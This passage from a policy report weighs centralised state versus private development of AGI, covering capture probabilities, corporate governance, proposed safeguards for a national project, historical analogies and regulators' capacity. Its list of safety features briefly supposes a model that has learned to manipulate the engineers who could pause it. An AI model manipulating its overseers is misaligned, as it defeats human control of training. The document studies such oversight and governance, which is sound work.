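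If there are three independent projects of similar strength, two uncaptured projects could probably stop the third, so a takeover requires capturing at least two. The chance that exactly two are captured is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71%, and the chance that all three are captured is 0.05³, or 0.01%. The total is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the 5% risk with one project.

The result reverses for harms that any one project can cause alone, such as releasing a dangerous model. If each project has a 5% chance of causing such a harm, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 14%.

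| Type of harm | One project | Three independent projects | Three projects that share one fate half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, if it requires two of the three | 5% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Harm that one project can cause alone | 5% | 14% | 9.6% |

Two people can therefore accept the same arithmetic and want opposite policies, if one mainly fears misuse and the other mainly fears dictatorship.

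Independence is a generous assumption. A president with emergency powers could put pressure on all three companies at once, and a foreign intelligence service that got into one would try the same method on the others. If the projects stand or fall together half the time and are independent otherwise, as in the last column of the table, the risk of a takeover is 2.9%, four times the independent figure but still well below 5%. If they always stood or fell together, having three projects would give no protection. Soft nationalisation might come close to this even without a merger, because every company would depend on the same few officials.

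The three projects could, however, be run considerably worse than the single one before the chance of at least two being captured reached 5%. If they are independent, each could have a chance of capture of about 13.5%.

The assumption that a takeover requires two projects may be the weakest. It holds only if the other projects are close enough to the leader to stop it. If one company is far ahead, capturing it may be enough. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about a runaway leader and suggest ways to keep the gap small. A government could supervise how the leading company trains and uses its AI, make it offer the public cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Selling weights would keep rivals close, but the weights could then be stolen from more places.

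### If the first AGI project came to rule

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen if nobody could stop the leading project. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then improves very rapidly and becomes a superintelligence, the board controls a system that might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a de facto world government, and it alone would decide whether to give power back.

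This scenario requires AI progress to be fast, sustained, and largely independent of outside suppliers. If any of these conditions fails, other countries have more time to respond. Forethought treats the scenario as one of several possibilities and draws only tentative conclusions about it.

A private company is the developer least likely to gain unchecked power. Its own government starts with far more military and police power, can monitor the company, and can seize it. A national government has no such authority above it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, but these are crude and dangerous ways to restrain it.

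Even so, the scenario of a project coming to rule makes Forethought more favourable to a government-led project. If a company's project came to rule, its AGI might answer to the chief executive, or to a board that the chief executive could outwit or ignore. Even an obedient company would answer to its largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Democracies at least have institutions designed to control political power, and centuries of practice with them.

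A company is less likely than a state project to become a world government, but would probably make a worse one. Which poses the greater risk of dictatorship depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that a state project has a 10% chance of becoming a world government and a 30% chance of becoming a dictatorship if it does, for a total risk of 3%. If the same chances for a company are 3% and 90%, its total risk is 2.7%. Slightly different guesses would make the company the greater risk.

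Forethought also expects a government to take over a private project eventually, hastily and without foreign partners. That is a good reason to plan for a takeover, but less of one to start it now.

### Ball's and Amodei's warnings

Governments can concentrate some of this power without merging anything. Ball's main worry in June 2026 was the executive order that created the voluntary 30-day testing process. Under the order, models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold go to the government first. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the director of the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence agency, sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who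 may use these models are quietly moving out of open political debate.

Ball fears that agencies will use secret standards to test models the public doesn't know exist. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a government monopoly on the best models could badly damage civil liberties, and that he would say so whoever was president. He also thinks secrecy leads to bad decisions, because it leaves the work to perhaps twenty officials, most of them with little background in AI. When a policy is public, a whole society can work on the problem and Congress can use what people learn.

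Ball was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in selling its models without delay. But he had also worked in the same administration, and he called the NSA's experts excellent. His argument about decision-making seems right whatever his motives. However, the order falls well short of the monopoly he describes. The companies keep their model weights, still have competitors and still have reasons to sell, so the order mainly removes public scrutiny.

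In *Locked Down*, Leicht considers more security control over AI inevitable and partly justified, but fears it will put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He would divide this power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about his own company in September 2026. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said he found it strange and uncomfortable that a private company was building this technology. Asked whether he would give it up to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", but feared that a single one "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could". He preferred some form of joint governance by elected governments, but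 did not promise to hand anything over.

A head of government could seize power more easily than a company could, because a company would have to get past the police and the army, which a head of government already commands. Amodei's alternative, joint governance, might not be ready in time. According to a transcript in the newsletter Obsolete, he said it would take years to arrange, but he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

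### Private control is concentrated too

Leaving AGI to companies doesn't spread power very widely. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, in October 2026, shows how few people may be in charge. Its seven co-founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, which owns one special share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and public investors have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides how to use the share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them are therefore enough.

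However, the founders can't choose the whole board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, intended to have five independent trustees, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders' vote covers the remaining directors and shareholder proposals generally, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This restrains any one founder much better than an arrangement like SpaceX's, where Elon Musk holds the power, but it still leaves the top decisions to about a dozen people, none of whom the public elected.

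Elected governments have a legitimacy that the people running AI companies lack. Obsolete argues that nobody voted for AGI and that Amodei, perhaps more than anyone, made the decision for everyone else. Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles for Anthropic's AI, but the company was free to ignore their answers, and nobody asked them whether it should build the technology at all.

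A government's democratic mandate supports public authority over AGI, but it less clearly supports public ownership. Voters authorise a government to rule within limits, which can be enforced because officials can refuse unlawful orders, courts can block them and voters can remove the people who gave them at the next election. An executive that controlled AGI could weaken the institutions that make the government legitimate. A legislature could instead regulate several companies under the same democratic mandate, without giving the executive sole control of the technology.

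### Seven safety features and who would enforce them

Advocates of a state project can reply that its designers could build in safeguards from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* offers a detailed plan for doing so, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. It proposes seven features, which depend on quite different authorities to work.

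| Feature | What the project would do | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and can dissent through a protected channel | Project rules and whistleblower law, which would need amending |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | Managers at first, then the Board |
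| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or reject large training runs and internal uses of models | An act of Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Possibly a special inspector general, alongside existing federal auditors |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track foreign projects and prepare for crises, including a coup inside the project | The executive branch |
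| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Government funding, and later a treaty if states agree on one |
| Automated research plan | Limits apply to what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | The Board |

Under the pause protocols, a worried engineer would ask a designated contact to stop the training run. That contact would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. If nobody resolved the concern, the Board would decide whether to continue. Before each major stage of development, technical teams would also need to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and only a supermajority of the Board could let them proceed. The president could also order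 an immediate halt.

Most of this depends on the Board. One model for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its five members need Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to the same party. But the Department of Energy can reject that body's recommendations as long as it responds to them. The AGI Board would need binding powers, which only Congress could grant. Congress would also have to act before the executive became used to running the project alone. Even then, the president would nominate the members, and the Board would offer little protection if the president could also dismiss them at will.

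A more basic limitation is that the Board would judge whether a model is technically safe and leave the strategic use of AI to the rest of the government. A technically safe model that helped the president spy on political opponents could therefore pass every checkpoint. *Safety Features* explicitly leaves the risk of concentrated power outside its scope, apart from its plan for responding to an internal coup, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Those measures might stop rogue engineers, but they would be much less useful against a president, who commands the military.

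Staff could still raise the alarm, but the law might not protect them. Contractors must show "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard when experts disagree so much about AI risk. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Automation would also make research harder to oversee, and better law would not fix that. If AI makes research 30 times faster, people may need 30 times as many hours to review it. *Safety Features* recommends a hard limit on how much AI speeds up research, but the Board would have to keep that limit in place while officials worried about China.

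The seven features would be well worth having to guard against loss of control. To limit power directly, Hadshar and Davidson suggest confining a central project to the initial training and safety testing of models. The government could also bar the project from political lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which could adapt them and compete to sell access. Sharing would restore some of the access that a merger removes, but the state could reverse the policy that requires it, whereas companies share their own models because they would otherwise lose business. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and in 2024 they had seen no plan that came close to answering this adequately.

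### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would probably be bad overall, because it would concentrate power. It argues more firmly that nobody should be sure centralisation would be good. The benefits would probably not make up for the danger, it argues, because China would probably speed up too and the American government could regulate and protect several projects.

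Each of those judgements could be wrong. Good enough security may be possible only for a single project. Regulation may fail because the field is young and good rules are hard to write. China may lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead and might leave more time for safety work. Someone may also design a central project with robust limits on its power.

Whether a single project is preferable also depends on how the risk of dictatorship compares with the risk from misaligned AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they had not modelled the trade-off between the two risks. A reader who puts that chance at 50%, and who thinks a merger would reduce it substantially, could accept their entire argument about coups and still want a single project.

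Centralisation may be unavoidable, in which case there would be no choice to make, but this seems unlikely. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also get what they need through defence contracts, without centralising development.

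Hadshar and Davidson think that whether there is one AGI project or several matters much less than how well the government handles either arrangement. They also expect that if one arrangement can be done well, so can the other, because both require a competent American government. This weakens a common argument for a state project, that the government can't be trusted to regulate several companies well. A government that regulates badly would probably also run the only AGI project badly, and its mistakes would be harder for anyone else to correct.

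## Governments as owners and operators of dangerous technology

Whether state ownership makes a dangerous technology safer depends only partly on the government's competence. Ownership also changes what managers gain by cutting corners or making improvements, so the same person might behave differently in a public laboratory than in a private one. Economists have a useful model of this effect, and there is some evidence from nuclear technology and public utilities.

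### What an owner gains from cutting corners

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. If a contract could specify everything the government wanted, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government and the contractor would have to deliver the same service. But real contracts have gaps. A prison contract can specify the calories in a prisoner's meals, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force.

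In the model, a manager can put effort into two things that the contract doesn't cover. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on improving quality adds β(i), after any extra cost. Society's net gain is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A private contractor can cut costs without anyone's permission and keep the whole saving, while the public bears the loss of quality. But to earn anything from an improvement, the contractor must negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i. This expression omits the damage, b(e), so the contractor cuts costs too much. It also improves quality too little, because half the benefit goes to the government.

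A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so the two sides bargain over the saving minus the damage. The government can also replace the manager and keep all but a share λ of the gain, so the manager maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i. The manager therefore has no reason to ruin quality to save money, but also has little reason to improve anything.

Private ownership is always cheaper in this model, but quality can be better or worse. Public ownership is better when the harm from cost-cutting almost equals the savings, provided that improvements matter little or that public staff are hard to replace and so have a reasonable incentive to make them. Private ownership is better when cost-cutting does little harm.

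Hart and colleagues' evidence from prisons is thin, as they admit, but it shows how gaps in contracts matter. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although differences in reporting may explain some of the difference. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor hired people who had guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract allowed. The contractor also trained them less than the contract required, and the government did little about it.

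### Where AGI fits

Hart and colleagues did not discuss AI, so applying their model to AGI extends their argument. Safety is very hard to write into a contract, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a highly capable system will behave well after its release, and a developer can save time and money by testing less. This favours public ownership, but the great importance of new ideas, for both safety and usefulness, favours private ownership.

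A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the two interact. Suppose that c(e) = 4√e, each dollar saved does d dollars of damage, and β(i) = 4v√i, where v is the value of improvements. Public staff are partly replaceable (λ = 0.5). The table gives society's net gain.

| Damage per dollar saved (d) | Private, v = 1 | Public, v = 1 | Private, v = 2 | Public, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
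| $0.25 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| $0.90 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| $2.00 | −9.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

When the damage is 90 cents, the better owner depends on how much improvements are worth, but when it is two dollars, public ownership is better in both cases. Hart and colleagues rule out damage that large by assuming that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. That assumption is hard to defend for AGI, since skipping a month of tests might save a few million dollars but contribute to a catastrophe.

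This argument for state ownership assumes that the government wants what society wants. Hart and colleagues relax that assumption in two ways. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe than a future public manager would. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs keeps too much in public hands. The model does not cover a government that would use the service against its own citizens, or one that is in a hurry. Having to ask permission restrains a public manager only if the government would refuse a dangerous shortcut, and a government racing China might demand one.

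Better regulation could also reduce the need for government ownership. Hart and colleagues treat a regulation as another incomplete contract, so a rule that requires particular safety tests closes some of the gaps a private owner could exploit. As the tests improve, the case for regulated private ownership of AGI gets stronger.

They would have private companies make most weapons, because innovation matters and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. But they would keep nuclear weapons and the armed forces public, since a private owner could hold the country to ransom. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a private owner to break the contract, which might be too late. Today's commercial AI models mostly resemble the weapons they would leave to private companies, while an AGI that could defeat an army would be closer to nuclear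 weapons or the armed forces. Even then, a government might get much of the benefit of ownership from a legal power to halt a company's work before any breach of contract.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual evidence that a government can build a dangerous technology well, and it was fast. The Library of Congress dates the work from autumn 1942 to summer 1945. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, it cost $2 billion at the time and directly employed over 125,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that secrecy let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him.

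Congress knew very little about the Manhattan Project. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for the bomb when only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. Patterson (1945), then under secretary of war, recalled in a memo that the funding came from Army engineering funds and a budget for speeding up production. Officials had mentioned the project only "in a general way" in secret sessions with a House subcommittee. Lawmakers who knew so little could hardly have judged whether the project was safe. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) counts this minimal notice to Congress among the practices that later secret programmes copied.

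The Manhattan Project's lack of oversight is a better guide to a national AGI project than its speed. A modern president could easily hide the models' capabilities from Congress, though hiding the cost of their enormous data centres would be difficult. Groves's scientists moved towards a definite target and could confirm they had reached it by detonating a bomb. An AGI project would have no equally clear test of success, and it would take over companies that already move quickly. The Manhattan Project also provides no evidence that a government would slow down, which people need if they want a state project for the sake of caution.

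The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass were all at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, at the same time, and none knew the others were spies. In 2019, declassified files revealed a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Security officers caught spies at other sites. But most of those who helped the Soviet Union were volunteers acting on their political beliefs, and OSTI thinks it very unlikely that anyone could have kept them all out.

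The secrecy around the atomic bomb project also helped reveal it. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin after noticing that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped appearing, which he took as a sign of secret work on a bomb. If the top AI researchers all stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site, China would probably infer that a secret AGI project was under way.

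Theft of an AGI could do more damage than theft of the atomic bomb's design did. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American design by 1945 but didn't test a bomb until August 1949, whereas a thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Weights may be easier to protect, though, because a laboratory can limit how much data leaves its computers but can't stop a physicist from remembering a design. The Soviet case is decent evidence that military security can fail against insiders, but weak evidence about ownership, since nobody knows whether a private company would have kept the bomb secret any better.

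### One agency as promoter and regulator

In 1946, while the United States was proposing international ownership of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Manhattan Project's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* explains that a 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and directed the AEC both to encourage it and to regulate its safety. The AEC was supposed to protect the public without holding back the industry with overly strict rules. It also developed and tested nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom*, a history available from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that weapons and promotion took up most of the AEC's attention and resources.

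In the 1960s, critics said the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too lax. The Commission had put its regulators under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a separate location in 1963, but the criticism continued. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should regulate it and develop it. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Commission (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a second agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development.

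This history shows that an agency with a stake in an industry's success can lose the trust of that industry's own supporters, though it doesn't prove that an independent regulator would have made reactors safer in the 1960s. The lesson applies quite directly to a government that decides whether AI models are safe while owning shares in the companies that make them, or counting on those companies to beat China. A single state project would have a worse conflict, because it would be judging its own work unless Congress created a separate authority over it. Congress took twenty years to undo the arrangement it made in 1954, and it may not have that long with AGI.

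### How public bodies respond to rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tested whether public bodies obey an outside regulator as well as private firms do. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

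Their statistical models compared public and private facilities in the same state and year, and adjusted for factors such as the facility's size or type, its past violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | 1 percentage point more likely (9% above the average) | Yes |
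| High-priority air violation in a year | 1 percentage point more likely (20% above) | Yes |
| Health violations at a water utility | 0.02 more a year (14% above) | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations at a water utility | 0.18 more a year (29% above) | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

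The differences in violations are consistent but small in absolute terms. The evidence of lenient punishment comes mostly from the result for fines. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to all large polluters, public facilities still broke the rules slightly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), and the study doesn't show that selling public utilities would make them cleaner.

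The explanation matters more for AGI than the percentages do. A public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for compliance, while a firm can often pass the cost on to customers. Fining a public body takes money from the public the regulator is protecting, and a regulator can hardly close the only water supplier in town or, in Konisky and Teodoro's example, put the US Navy out of business. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court rulings over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

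Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments. A national AGI project would have far more powerful backers than a town's waterworks, so a regulator would probably find it harder to punish. However, a private company could become almost as hard to punish or shut down if the armed forces depended on its models.

### The ownership proposals of 2026

Several Americans proposed in 2026 that the government should own some or all of the leading AI companies, although not all of them wanted it to build AGI. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the two companies only if they fail financially. The companies' research would go to national laboratories answerable to Congress, and public utilities would run their data centres. Schneier and Sanders want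 the laboratories to make AI more useful and to drop the goal of AGI, which they call fanciful. Their plan would rescue a useful service but do little about the danger of AGI, because investors are unlikely to have abandoned a company that is about to build it.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies now, without paying their owners. This would face serious legal obstacles, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Act mainly covers contracts and supplies. It might also work against one of his aims. He objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, but seizing them under a defence law would probably bring their models further into it.

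Senator Bernie Sanders prefers partial public ownership. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The shares would go into a public fund run by seven commissioners. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

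The dividend is an attractive way to share AGI's benefits, but it conflicts with the commission's power to slow AI down. Commissioners who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons could reduce a payment to every voter. They would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, and the public would share it. Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the president could still veto the bill.

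The Trump administration has considered smaller stakes. On 5 June 2026 Trump said his team would "look into" AI companies giving the public a share of their ownership, and officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks about buying shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that nobody abroad would trust an AI company partly owned by the US government, much as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei (quoted in Buntz, 2026).

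Kalash thinks a small government stake could help the companies look less like a private grab for wealth, but fears that a government with shares would be slower to investigate them. He would put the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, keep officials off the boards, and rule out any exemption from competition, liability or safety law. These precautions seem sensible, but they also mean the stake would share profits without directly affecting safety. In Hart and colleagues' model, ownership matters because the owner can approve or refuse changes, and a passive 5% stake leaves those decisions with the company.

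### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, rejects all of these arrangements, including small government stakes. He argues that officials, rather than competition, would determine which companies and ideas succeed, that companies would focus on pleasing politicians, and that America would lose the private investment behind its lead over China. He would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable regulations instead.

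Thierer's objection about innovation won't persuade people who think AGI is arriving too fast. His main example of political favouritism also doesn't fully support his case against state ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines from competition, but it regulated private airlines and didn't own them. If the example counts against state ownership, it also counts against regulation, and he is willing to accept some forms of regulation.

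Thierer is more convincing about political interference. The administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about an election or a war. Banning equity stakes wouldn't end the problem, since his own account of the Federal Communications Commission shows that officials can threaten broadcasters without owning them. But a stake would give officials another means of pressure, which they could use with less public scrutiny than a law.

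### Whether the state could keep what it took

A government that took over a laboratory might acquire less than it expected. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier laboratory to argue that building a leading model depends on the largely unwritten judgement of a fairly small number of researchers. These researchers can easily move to a rival, partly because California doesn't enforce agreements that would prevent it. Many are already rich, and many have strong views about how people should use AI.

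The essay imagines a dispute in which the government forces a laboratory to make a model stop refusing certain military work. The laboratory obeys, but its staff stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Officials can replace the chief executive, but they can't make researchers work 80-hour weeks. A few senior researchers resign, and their teams need reorganising. Investors worry about political interference, the company struggles to pay for its computing contracts, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

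This story is not a forecast. A government that offered good pay and a cause people believed in might keep most of the staff. Schneier and Sanders's plan would have more trouble keeping them, because it would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels. Leaks may be a worse problem than resignations. The spies at Los Alamos were mostly volunteers with strong convictions, and a government that forced equally committed people into secret work might face both.

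jhallard also offers the best reply to this argument. Laboratories are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may fall apart under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. In Hart and colleagues' terms, automation lowers λ, the share of the gains that the government would lose by replacing the staff. A patient government could therefore wait until it no longer needed the researchers' goodwill. By then, though, the project would have far fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order or warn the public about one.

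## Whether governments have the capacity to regulate frontier AI

A government that leaves AGI in private hands still has to supervise the companies building it. One argument for a state project is that governments can't do this. Regulatory capacity means the staff, money, information, legal power and speed a government needs to make rules work. A shortage of one can waste the others. An agency's engineers can only give advice if it has no legal power, and an agency with strong powers still needs engineers to tell whether a company's safety report is any good.

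### Three agencies and a company

The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration recently gave it a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its counterparts are Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

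Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million, and UK AISI's budget is almost six times that. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. It lists a budget of £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The EU's AI Office has over 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

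The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, gives a rough idea of how AI companies' spending compares with these agencies' budgets. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would put its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months. A company that just met the spending threshold would average about $3.3 billion a year, spending the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation in a little over a day.

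| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | Voluntary agreements | None |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Voluntary, often before release | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 140 staff | Compulsory since 2 August 2026 | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
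| A company just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier | About $3.3 billion a year for AI development | Its own | Decides for itself |

The staffing gap between governments and AI companies is also large. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are due to join them. The employees yet to move may alone be as numerous as the British institute's technical staff.

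These comparisons overstate the problem somewhat, because a regulator only has to check frontier models, not train them. The think tank IFP estimates that, of the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, basic evaluations and standards would cost $26 million a year and the full list up to $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would have $850 million.

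The administration's plan for fiscal 2027 would raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). A House bill to establish the centre in law would give it $20 million. Both proposals fall far short of the roughly $100 million that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs, as he told a hearing covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The federal government can afford hundreds of fighter jets, so it is underfunding the centre by choice.

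Hiring is harder to fix. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, the top of the normal federal scale, or about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. Senior researchers would want more than the scale allows. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

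Politics can make hiring even harder. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, and Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His replacement resigned within months. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that distrusts a company's former staff will have fewer candidates.

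### What a cheap test can miss

An agency's budget also affects how much it can learn about a model. The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-cost tests can understate how good a model is at hacking, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent with more computing time can try more ways to break into a system. A cheap test therefore shows only the least a model can do, so a regulator short of money will probably err mostly by passing dangerous models.

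Agencies that rely on voluntary access also get only the access that companies offer. Even so, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often reduced or removed a model's safeguards to help the testers. But access was uneven. Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, had been out for weeks before the American agency that defends critical infrastructure could use it, according to IFP. *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* (The Decoder) reports that the European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still couldn't say whether it would get access, while the British institute had already tested the model.

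The British institute is the best evidence that a government can acquire this expertise. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute did this work on less than 3% of the budget of the hypothetical developer in the table, and the companies whose models it tested are far richer than it is. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, so its published record may understate its findings.

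Finding a flaw in a finished model is a fairly limited task, but judging whether a company can safely let AI run its research would require testers to have access to the company's internal systems for months. A company has good reason to accept free help fixing its product, but it may be much less willing to let in testers who might tell it to stop.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Neither federal officials nor companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the administration used export controls to block Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

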